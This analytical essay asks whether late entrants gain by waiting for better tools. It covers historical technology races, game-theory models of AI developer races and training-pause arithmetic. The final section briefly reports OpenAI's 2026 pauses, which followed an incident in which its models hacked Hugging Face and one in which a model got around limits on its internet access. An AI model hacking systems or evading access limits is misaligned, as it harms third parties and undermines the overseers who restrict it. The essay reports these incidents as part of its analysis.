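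The public project's eight-year head start helped it so little partly because its planners had also planned to wait. They spent the early years mapping the chromosomes and making sequencing cheaper, and left most of the sequencing until later.

Celera also benefited from its rival's data. The public laboratories posted new sequence within a day, and Celera cut it into 550-letter pieces and added them to its own data. In the regions they covered, the borrowed pieces made up a little over a third of the data. In 2002, three leaders of the public project argued that these pieces had carried much of the public project's assembly into Celera's, so the result did not show that Celera's method worked (Maher, *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*).

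*Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) answers most of this objection. It describes a 2001 assembly that Celera made from its own reads. About 97% of that assembly matched the nearly complete public sequence in order and orientation, so Celera could probably have produced a good draft without the public data. The wait calculation explains how Celera caught up, but it didn't win, because the public project also switched to the new machines.

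### The Comet and the Boeing 707

The de Havilland Comet, a British airliner, carried the first fare-paying jet passengers in May 1952. Metal fatigue destroyed two Comets in flight in early 1954, and the aircraft did not return to regular airline service until 1958. Even so, the redesigned Comet 4 began carrying passengers across the Atlantic on 4 October that year, three weeks before Boeing's 707 did.

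Boeing's 707 outsold de Havilland's Comet, with more than 800 built compared with 114 Comets. Each 707 carried roughly twice as many passengers as a Comet 4. The Comet's layout partly tied de Havilland to older technology, because its engines sat inside the wings, where bigger ones were hard to fit. Boeing hung the 707's engines below the wings, as it had on a bomber in the 1940s.

Jet engines would have improved without the Comet. The US Air Force paid to develop the engine used in the first 707s, and it ordered tankers based on the same prototype as the 707, which spread Boeing's costs. Boeing also gained from the Comet's failures. British investigators put a whole Comet in a water tank, varied the cabin pressure until the cabin burst, and published their findings. But Boeing's prototype first flew in July 1954, before the investigators reported, so Boeing had not waited for their findings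 before designing its aircraft.

Boeing won partly because it had better engines, but it also had military money and a larger aircraft, and de Havilland lost four years to the Comet crashes. Boeing learned about metal fatigue from those crashes, and might otherwise have had to learn about it from crashes of its own.

### Japanese high-definition television

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, began research on high-definition television in 1964 and started daily trial broadcasts by satellite in 1989. Its system, MUSE, was analogue, so it sent the picture as a continuously varying signal. American regulators began looking for a standard in 1987, soon after NHK demonstrated its system in Washington. In June 1990 General Instrument, a US equipment maker, proposed sending the picture entirely as digital data. The United States adopted a digital standard in 1996, and stations began using it in 1998.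 Japan started its own digital high-definition broadcasts in 2000 and shut MUSE down in 2007.

NHK chose its format before affordable chips could compress and decode a digital picture fast enough. Once viewers owned MUSE sets, it couldn't switch without making them obsolete. Chips and compression methods would have improved without NHK. Of these cases, this one is most like a developer fixing its training recipe at the start of a long run. The later entrant did not finish first, but it had the better system by 2000.

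The Americans were also lucky. Most of the early proposals to the US regulator were analogue, and if it had chosen one of those in 1989, the United States would have had the same problem as Japan. The digital system also drew on NHK's work. Today's 1080-line format has the same total number of lines that NHK chose, 1,125, including those that never appear on screen.

### Protein simulation and AlphaFold

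Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. From the 1970s, researchers tried to compute the folding by simulating the forces between atoms. Each step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one millisecond takes around 500 billion steps. D. E. Shaw Research built a supercomputer called Anton to run these simulations. In 2011 it reported simulations in which twelve small proteins folded, none longer than 80 amino acids.

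DeepMind's AlphaFold instead predicted a protein's final shape without simulating its motion. In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished structures, it reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. Training took around 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

Faster chips helped, but AlphaFold also needed measured protein structures to learn from. Laboratories had deposited about 170,000 of them in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. The data bank's managers estimate that replacing each one would cost about $100,000, which puts the total at about $17 billion. If the laboratories had waited for better computers instead of measuring proteins, AlphaFold would have had almost no data to train on.

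AlphaFold overtook the simulators mainly by using protein structures that other people had measured. Anyone could download those structures, so Anton's builders could have switched tools too. Their goal was also partly different, because a simulation shows how a protein moves, while AlphaFold was designed to predict its final shape.

### The factoring records of 2026

The RSA encryption system relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. Its inventors published a 129-digit challenge in 1977, and one of them estimated that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored it in eight months in 1993 and 1994, according to *Integer factorization records*. Anyone who had started in 1977 and kept using that year's methods would have wasted the effort. This fits the wait calculation well, except that nobody is known to have made such an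 attempt.

The latest factoring records look similar at first. The record had stood since 2020 when people working with AI agents broke it twice in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The computing times below come from *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring. GPUs are chips that do many calculations in parallel, and developers also use them to train AI models.

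| Number | Size | Factored | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored RSA-260 with an already well-known algorithm. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu moved an open-source program, CADO-NFS, onto GPUs, and AI agents helped write and tune the code. The main computation took about two weeks and cost around $414,000. Lu estimates that the most expensive stage cost a tenth of what it would have with the best previously public methods.

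But the 2020 team could have factored RSA-260 without waiting. By the standard formula for this algorithm, factoring it takes about 2.6 times as much work as factoring RSA-250, or roughly 7,000 core-years with the 2020 software. That is three months on 28,000 processor cores, far below the 26-month threshold that Gottbrath and colleagues calculated. A team with that many cores could have finished within a year of the earlier record. The record probably lasted until 2026 because nobody thought breaking it was worth the computing time and engineering.

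The new record holders also depended on earlier ones. Several members of the team that factored RSA-250 helped develop CADO-NFS, and without their work Lu would have had far more to build. GPU factoring was advancing elsewhere too. Heinrichs and Januszewski's *cuda-mpqs* describes a separate program that ran a different algorithm entirely on GPUs and factored a 512-bit challenge number in July 2026.

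Lu published a technical description on 9 September. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring the larger number with Anthropic's Claude ten days later. The computation took about ten days, so Weis, who works at Anthropic, had probably done much of the preparation before Lu's description came out. By the same formula, RSA-896 needed about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and it took 2.2 times as many GPU-years, so efficiency improved little in the 16 days between the records. Weis mainly had more computing power available, from GPUs that would otherwise have been idle.

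### Early starters that stayed ahead

In 1999 Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, set a puzzle that required squaring a number about 80 trillion times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. Rivest expected the puzzle to take 35 years, even for someone who bought the fastest new computer every year.

Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, ran the calculation on an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years. In March 2019 a team led by Simon Peffers, a former Intel engineer, started the same calculation on specially programmed chips that were about 20 times as fast and needed only two months. Fabrot finished on 15 April, 25 days before the team expected to, so the team would have won if it had started a month earlier.

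Fabrot was right to start at once. Desktop processors were getting faster at this kind of step-by-step work by perhaps 10% a year, and at that rate waiting helps only if the computation would otherwise take more than around ten years. At the faster rate that Gottbrath and colleagues assumed, Fabrot should have waited about a year and would have finished three or four months sooner. The team was fast because it used new hardware and a better way of doing the arithmetic, not because of the steady progress that the formula assumes.

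Space probes are a closer match to Kennedy's starships, because nobody can fit new engines after launch. Voyager 1 left Earth in September 1977, five and a half years after Pioneer 10, and overtook it in February 1998. It had a bigger rocket and used the gravity of both Jupiter and Saturn to gain speed. New Horizons left 28 years after Voyager 1 and set a record for launch speed, but it now travels at about 14 kilometres per second, compared with Voyager's 17, so it falls further behind every year. Neither later probe was sent to overtake an earlier one.

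### What studies of markets found

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, which gives a better estimate of how often late entrants win than a few famous races can. Earlier studies had found that pioneers had a market share of about 30%, but these relied on surveys of surviving firms. In one widely used database, 52% of firms described themselves as pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

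Golder and Tellis instead searched hundreds of articles and books, looking especially for ones written when each product was new. They counted the first firm to sell a product as the pioneer, whether or not it survived. They called the firm with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly the "early leader". Their results use market shares from 1990 and cover the 36 markets for which they had enough information.

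| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |
| Average date of entry | first | 13 years after the pioneer |

The surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19%, so about half of the gap with the earlier surveys comes from their leaving out pioneers that failed. In markets that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years.

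These numbers make waiting look better than it was. Golder and Tellis chose the early leaders for their success, so their low failure rate was to be expected. The table leaves out the many other late entrants that never led their markets. With about ten brands for each kind of product, picking the leader at random would give pioneers about 10% of the top places, and they had 11%. The study is good evidence that going first brought little lasting advantage, but much weaker evidence that it was a handicap.

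Its definition of failure is also broad, because a brand that disappeared counts as a failure even if its owners made a good profit first. The researchers acknowledge that they measured market share, not profit. Later research on industrial products compared 167 pioneers with 267 early followers and concluded that the benefits of going first usually outweighed the extra risk of failure.

Four pioneers still led their markets: Crisco shortening, Coca-Cola, Bell's telephone company and RCA in colour television. Golder and Tellis see only Crisco's lead as clearly due to being first. They think the cocaine and caffeine originally in Coca-Cola probably did as much to bring customers back as any advantage of going first. Bell dominated telephones only after a patent settlement that gave Western Union 20% of Bell's revenues for 17 years.

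A company can also enter a market late without having started work late. Xerox launched its office copier in 1959, nine years after 3M, and overtook 3M. But Chester Carlson had made the first copy by Xerox's process in 1938. Rather than waiting, Xerox worked for longer on a harder technology.

### Better tools or borrowed work?

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed the theory in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). A pioneer can build a technical lead, secure scarce supplies and win customers who find it hard to switch. Golder and Tellis take four disadvantages of pioneering from the review: rivals can copy the pioneer's work cheaply, technology can change, customers' tastes can change, and a successful firm may be slow to respond. Only a change in technology resembles the wait calculation, and only if the pioneer can't adopt the new technology.

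In a 1981 study of 48 products, Edwin Mansfield and colleagues found that imitators spent on average about 65% as much as the original innovator and took about 70% as long. Imitators benefit from waiting only if another firm goes first, and if every firm waits, the product never appears. In contrast, AI developers can all benefit from waiting for faster computers at the same time, as long as other people keep improving the computers.

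*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which Golder later co-wrote, covers 36 product categories. It measures "vintage effects", the advantage that later entrants get from newer technology. Where these effects were large, pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often. Pioneers also did worse where customers cared most about quality, and better where customers wanted variety. This supports the idea behind the wait calculation, although the study doesn't separate pioneers that couldn't change their technology from those that chose not to.

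Late entrants have other ways to win. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes how Nestlé's Taster's Choice overtook Maxim, the pioneer in freeze-dried coffee, by finding a better position in the market. It also cites Gillette, which kept improving its razors and passed Star, which had started selling 27 years earlier. IBM sold its first large computer only two years after Remington Rand's Univac and dominated the market by 1955. Two years is too short for better components to explain much of its success, but IBM already supplied punched-card machines to many of the same customers.

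The next table puts the individual cases side by side.

| Race | Was the early entrant stuck with old tools? | Would the tools have improved without it? | Who finished first? | Main reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | no | mostly | tie on the draft | both sides used the new machines |
| Comet and 707 | partly | yes | Comet | military money, a larger aircraft, the Comet's crashes |
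| High-definition television | yes | yes | Japan | digital technology, and lucky timing |
| Protein structures | no | yes | AlphaFold | other laboratories' measurements |
| RSA records of 2026 | no | partly | no rival attempt known | idle GPUs, AI agents, earlier software |
| Rivest's puzzle | no, but desktops barely improved | yes | early starter | rivals began a month too late |
| Pioneer 10 and Voyager 1 | yes | mostly | Voyager 1 | a bigger rocket and two planetary flybys |

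Of the first five results, the wait calculation is the main explanation only for television. It partly explains two others, Celera's rapid catching up and the 707's better engines. It explains little about AlphaFold, which depended on other people's data, or the RSA records, which an earlier team could have set with enough computers. Voyager 1 fits the calculation well, but it wasn't racing Pioneer 10.

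Golder and Tellis's data on ordinary markets are only a rough guide. Pioneers failed in 12 of 18 markets for durable goods, such as video recorders, but in only 5 of 18 for goods such as soap and soft drinks. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. With so few markets, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the true failure rates were equal. Even if technological change explains the whole gap, it accounts for only 7 of the 17 failures, and some of those seven pioneers could have adopted the newer technology themselves.

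## Does the gain from waiting slow a race between AI developers?

A developer that trains later can use better methods, so it needs less compute to match an existing model. If methods improve at rate g and the later developer can use all of them, matching a model after a lag of t years takes e^(-gt) times the original compute. The table uses the threefold yearly rate and Epoch AI's sixfold estimate.

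| Lag | Compute needed, threefold progress | Compute needed, sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 76% | 64% |
| 6 months | 58% | 41% |
| 12 months | 33% | 17% |

Chips also get cheaper. With price-performance rising 1.35-fold a year, the six-month figures fall to 50% and 35% when measured in money.

These savings give a developer a reason to let someone else go first. They slow a race only if they exceed what the developer loses by coming second, and for the leading AI companies the loss is probably larger.

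New methods help a follower match the leader's old model with less compute, but not overtake the leader, which can use the same methods in its next run. Some methods may also never reach the follower. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes that better methods benefit everyone when it models how smaller developers catch up, but notes that secrecy could slow their progress substantially. If only half of the growth in efficiency reached the follower, a six-month lag at the threefold annual rate would cut the compute it needs to match the old model to 76% of the original, instead of 58%.

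### What followers gain by copying

Knowing that something works is useful in itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their models.

Training on a leader's outputs helps followers more. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model, the results depended heavily on the test. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 84% on a mathematics test, against 97% for R1, but only 34% on hard science questions, against 71.5%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that such training can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If it cut compute to a third, and the follower also gained from six months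 of progress at a threefold annual rate, the follower would need about 19% of the leader's compute. The true saving is probably smaller, because the two effects overlap.

The follower still has to pay for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Even a company that learned a leader's methods on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

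### Two opposite games

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) models two firms that can adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. Each firm commits to an adoption date in advance. In the model, one firm adopts early and the other later, and the early one earns more.

Without that commitment, the firms race. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that if the best date to go first is, say, three years away, a rival will try to adopt slightly before then, so the first firm will try to adopt earlier still. This continues until going first is so early, and so expensive, that it is no more profitable than going second. In this pre-emption game, fear of being second makes firms start too soon. But if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can adopt late together.

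In a waiting game, each firm would rather go second. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes how this can happen when nobody knows whether a technology will work. The first firm to adopt takes the risk, and the other watches to see whether it succeeds. If success is likely, the firms race to be first, but below a certain probability they wait for each other. A small fall in the chance of success can leave both better off, because they stop wasting money on starting early.

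Steady improvement can also favour the second firm. In *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993), one firm may launch a basic product and enjoy a temporary monopoly while the other keeps developing the technology and eventually earns more. But in later work on a similar market, cited by Hoppe, firms always race to be first if quality improves at no cost to them, and going second earns more only if the research is expensive enough. AI research is very expensive, so a waiting game is at least plausible.

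Developers that already sell a model also earn money while they wait. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) analyses a game in which waiting brings in income and a firm's reserves help it hold out.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers can each start a training run now or in six months. The run costs $40 million now, or $23 million in six months for an equally good model. If only one developer starts now, the other can copy its methods and outputs, which halves the later cost to about $12 million. Each developer eventually earns $50 million from its model. Starting now earns another $20 million during the six months, which the developers split if both start now.

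The last column of the table covers the case where a developer that starts alone also takes $20 million of its rival's later earnings, because customers stay with the developer that started first.

| Choices | Profit if the lead fades | Profit if the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | $27 million each | $27 million each |
| Both start now | $20 million each | $20 million each |
| Only one starts now | starter $30 million, follower $38 million | starter $50 million, follower $18 million |

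If the lead fades, each developer hopes the other will start. But each would rather start alone and earn $30 million than earn $27 million when both wait. If they can't coordinate, the stable outcome is for each to start with a probability of one in seven, so both wait about 73% of the time.

If the lead lasts, each developer does better by starting now, whatever its rival does. Both start and make $20 million, although they would have made $27 million if both had waited.

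Going first pays more than going second once the starter takes more than $4 million of its rival's later earnings. Above $18 million, both start at once. If methods improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, these thresholds would rise only to $6 million and $22 million. In this example, the outcome depends much more on how long a lead lasts than on how fast methods improve, although faster progress does make waiting more attractive.

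### When losing looks worse than an accident

A developer can also get ahead by taking fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that differ in ability and choose how careful to be. Each team's score is its ability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The less careful the winner is, the more likely a disaster is.

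Suppose dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the ability range to the top, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. With two teams that don't know anyone's ability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If two teams know their own abilities, it is 67%, because weak teams take more risks to compensate. If the two uninformed teams mind losing only half as much, they take full precautions and the risk is zero. As in the money example, the teams' behavior depends largely on how much they mind coming second.

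Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger may not slow a race. If a disaster would hurt both developers equally no matter who caused it, neither can protect itself by letting the other go first, so the harm cancels out when each compares leading with following. As remedies, Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe releases or sharing the winner's prize.

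This result depends on the rival continuing regardless. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can see and respond to each other's decisions. When the danger is high enough compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. When monitoring is fairly fast but imperfect, each would rather stop second, so waiting for the other prolongs the race, whereas waiting for a rival to start first delays development.

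In January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

### How latecomers caught up

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, more than seven years after OpenAI began. The next table lists Epoch Capabilities Index scores and Epoch AI's training compute figures for xAI's Grok 4 and three other models. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

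| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, so xAI had reached the frontier within about two years, by spending heavily. A month after Grok 4, GPT-5 scored higher with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's compute. By the end of 2025, xAI's two Memphis data centres had computing power equal to about 550,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of the first centre and part of the second to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year. A latecomer with enough money can catch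 up fast, but xAI saved little or no compute by starting late.

DeepSeek had less access to advanced chips because of US export controls. It released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. For a follower four months behind, the formula would put compute at 69% of the leader's at the threefold rate, or 55% at the sixfold rate.

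However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that R1 was still 12 points behind OpenAI's model on their set of tests, and that an updated R1 closed this gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI's model was released. A tenfold saving over that time corresponds to 26-fold progress a year, which is within MIRI's range for catch-up progress.

The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, would have cost about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This figure excludes experiments and salaries, so it greatly understates what a follower must spend.

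Kimi K2.5 is a more extreme case. It came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about 9% of GPT-5's estimated compute. A six-month lag can't explain such a large reduction by itself. Moonshot, which developed Kimi, may have learned from other companies' models or tuned its own to the tests, and the compute estimate for GPT-5 may be too high.

### How far behind are open models?

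R1 and Kimi K2.5 are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Epoch AI found that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. When progress speeds up, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in capability.

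Tests of particular skills tend to show longer lags. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for a furniture-assembly test in September.

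Public tests may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are, because developers can tune their models to those tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to how well a follower's model would do on unfamiliar work.

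Cloutier and colleagues think open developers are catching up faster. The time those developers took to match the first closed model of each new type roughly halved from one generation to the next. It was 8.5 months for reasoning models and about five to six for agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software. But OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average during the agent period. At that rate, they would have released about three more models in the 4.8 months it took Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to pass Claude Opus 4.5.

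### Do leads fade or compound?

Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that leads shrink because knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 secret, but competitors learned from the model's release that reasoning models worked. Arbel and Tokson also think customers can switch between AI models fairly easily, so an early lead may not become a lasting monopoly.

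Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* similarly argues that nobody won lasting dominance by being first with electricity, cars or computers. A short lead would matter far more if AI suddenly began to improve itself very quickly, but the author doubts this will happen while AI depends so heavily on compute.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that leads compound because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods and models, and those models then help with the next round of research. The company thinks the United States could gain a 12- to 24-month lead over China by blocking chip smuggling, access to chips abroad and unauthorised training on American models' outputs. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these policies, but others also think compute is decisive.

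Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. But among major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold in about two years. This suggests that followers can match the leaders' past performance with relatively little compute, though they need many more chips to take the lead. The data end in March 2025, however, and Kaplan has since written that better methods drove most of the recent progress.

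Better methods may still favour developers with more chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Revenue from successful models also pays for more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company reportedly doubled its quarterly compute spending to about $6 billion in the second, according to Epoch AI.

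Anthropic's history is a good argument against the simplest version of this theory, in which leads in compute always compound. In both 2024 and 2025, its cloud computing bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, yet it was catching up with OpenAI in revenue.

As AI helps more with research, leads could last longer. A company can use its best model internally before rivals have anything comparable, so it may pull ahead even if the gap in compute stays the same. Arbel and Tokson reply that followers will catch up once their own models can help in the same way, unless the gains keep growing exponentially. Nobody has yet shown which effect will be stronger.

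In theory, a firm with even a tiny lead can, under some conditions, deter its rivals from competing at all, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. This depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. AI developers have often done so, which helps explain why those behind keep competing.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. American developers have stayed ahead throughout, but only by continuing to release better models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, credits China's open models with keeping its developers close despite their shortage of chips, while Anthropic puts more weight on loopholes and copying. Both explanations could be right, since open publication helps developers learn from each other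 and extra chips let them use what they learn.

Even a temporary lead can make a race worthwhile. In the example with two developers, going first pays more than going second if six months alone in the lead are worth over $28 million, even if the starter keeps no advantage afterwards. With revenues growing as fast as Anthropic's, a few months in the lead can be worth billions. This makes a pre-emption game more likely among the richest companies. A smaller developer that mainly wants a cheap, capable model has more reason to wait and copy.

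### Why delaying a run doesn't mean investing less

A developer that delays a training run still has little reason to slow its other work, because most of the gain from waiting comes from better methods, and discovering or copying those methods takes researchers and chips.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and plans to use 40,000 of them for a three-month training run. If it postpones the run by six months, it can use those 40,000 chips for experiments in the meantime. It still pays for all 100,000, and may order more to finish the later run faster. Its rivals would see it release the model later but spend no less.

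A shortage like the one in early 2026 also gives developers a reason to secure chips before they know exactly when they will train. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Buying chips can therefore be a pre-emption game even when the training runs are worth delaying.

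## How much does a pause delay the next model?

A pause usually delays the next model by less than the length of the pause, because chips and methods can keep improving while training is on hold. The next run then needs less time to reach the same capability.

Suppose a pause of d years begins just as a developer is about to start a run, which would take N years with the chips and methods of that day. Efficiency keeps improving at rate g, so after the pause the run takes N e^(-gd) years. The model is ready at d + N e^(-gd) instead of N, which gives:

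delay = d - N(1 - e^(-gd))

The second term is the training time that better chips and algorithms save. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, g is 1.40, and a three-month pause shortens any run that follows it by about 30%. An 8.6-month run then takes 6.1 months, so the pause delays the model by about two weeks. A three-month run then takes 2.1 months, so the delay is about two months.

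| Length of pause | Delay, 3-month run | Delay, 6-month run | Delay, 8.6-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 days | 4 days | under a day |
| 3 months | 2.1 months | 1.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 12 months | 9.7 months | 7.5 months | 5.5 months |

A pause delays a model more when its training run is short, because there is less training time to save by waiting. A three-month pause just before a 33-day run like Trinity Large's would delay the model by about 81 days. A 12-month run would finish about two weeks sooner with the pause, so its developer should have waited even without one.

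Better tools can shorten a training run by at most its full length, so each month added to a long pause delays the model by nearly a full month.

A developer can also make up some of the delay with extra chips. After a three-month pause, it could finish an 8.6-month run on the original date with about 8% more chips, if adding them didn't reduce efficiency. A six-month run would need 41% more. No number of extra chips would let a three-month run finish on time, because the pause lasts until the day the run was due to end.

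### If research stops too

All of this depends on methods continuing to improve during the pause. If the pause also stops research and the developer learns nothing from others, only the price-performance of chips improves, at a rate of 0.30. The developer benefits from that only if it hasn't yet bought its chips.

| What improves during a three-month pause | Delay, 3-month run | Delay, 8.6-month run |
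|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 2.1 months | 0.5 months |
| Methods only | 2.3 months | 0.9 months |
| Chips only | 2.8 months | 2.4 months |
| Nothing | 3 months | 3 months |

Whether a pause also stops research makes little difference to a short run, which is delayed by most of the pause's length either way. For a long run, stopping research can matter more than the length of the pause. A three-month pause in both training and research delays an 8.6-month run by 2.4 months, while a six-month pause in training alone delays it by 1.7 months.

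A real pause would probably fall somewhere between these cases. If half of the growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from large runs and stops during a three-month pause, the delay is 2.4 months for the three-month run and 1.4 months for the 8.6-month run.

A pause delays the next model less when algorithms improve faster. If they are now improving twice as fast as the threefold rate implies, a three-month pause delays a three-month run by 1.6 months instead of 2.1. But some of that speed may come from AI systems that help with research, and a pause that also kept staff from using the newest models would slow the progress that shortens the delay.

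### A pause in the middle of a run

If the pause comes partway through a run, the developer can save its progress and resume afterwards. The remaining training still takes just as long, so the model is delayed by the full length of the pause.

The alternative is to throw the run away and begin again with better methods. Suppose the developer had trained for s years when the pause began. By the end of the pause, s + d years have passed since the original start, so a fresh run takes N e^(-g(s+d)) years, while the old one needs another N - s. Starting afresh is quicker when:

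e^(-g(s+d)) < 1 - s/N

A developer halfway through an 8.6-month run, for example, has 4.3 months of training left. A new run would take 4.3 months only once efficiency has doubled since the original start, which takes 5.9 months at a rate of 1.40. The developer has already spent 4.3 of those months training, so the break-even pause is 1.6 months, or about seven weeks.

| Share of the run completed | Break-even pause, 3-month run | Break-even pause, 8.6-month run |
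|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 weeks | 10 days |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 7 weeks |
| 75% | 9.6 months | 5.4 months |

Restarting a run this short from scratch can save time only after a pause, because the methods keep improving while the old run is stopped.

Even when restarting is better than resuming, a pause during a run delays the model much more than the same pause before the run. After a three-month pause halfway through an 8.6-month run, a fresh run takes 3.7 months and the model is 2.4 months late, compared with 3 months late if the developer resumes the old run. The same pause just before the start would have delayed the model by two weeks.

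If research stops during the pause, restarting rarely makes sense. A pause at the halfway point would have to last nearly eight months, instead of seven weeks, for restarting to break even.

A developer can also go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the reinforcement learning. In that case, s and N refer to the reinforcement learning alone. The run is shorter, and a restart is a less attractive way to save time.

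### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause followed a July test in which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the second came after a model got around limits on its internet access in September. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the summer pause as the company's first in response to safety concerns.

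Accounts of the summer pause disagree about when it happened. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI "would pause" some training. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, describes a two-week pause in the past tense. OpenAI's later post, *Path to Astra* (2026), says the two weeks came after the Hugging Face incident and that smaller-scale work then continued. Neither OpenAI post gives exact dates, but the pause must have fallen between the July incident and 18 August.

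Two other halts overlapped with or followed it, which probably explains some of the confusion. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was stopping some work on Astra, its next model, because Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI also held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

| When | What OpenAI halted | What continued |
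|---|---|---|
| Two weeks between the July incident and 18 August | reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra | other research and customer products |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Astra work that met them |
| Until 28 August | its largest reinforcement learning run | smaller training runs and evaluations |
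| September, until 1 October | training and evaluation of its most capable models, and running them with tools | work with less capable models |

OpenAI called the largest run "planned" on 18 August but wrote on 1 September that the run had been "restarted", so it is unclear whether it had begun before the pause. If it had, OpenAI lost the whole time, which was at least the ten days from 18 to 28 August, but if it had not, better methods could make up for part of the wait.

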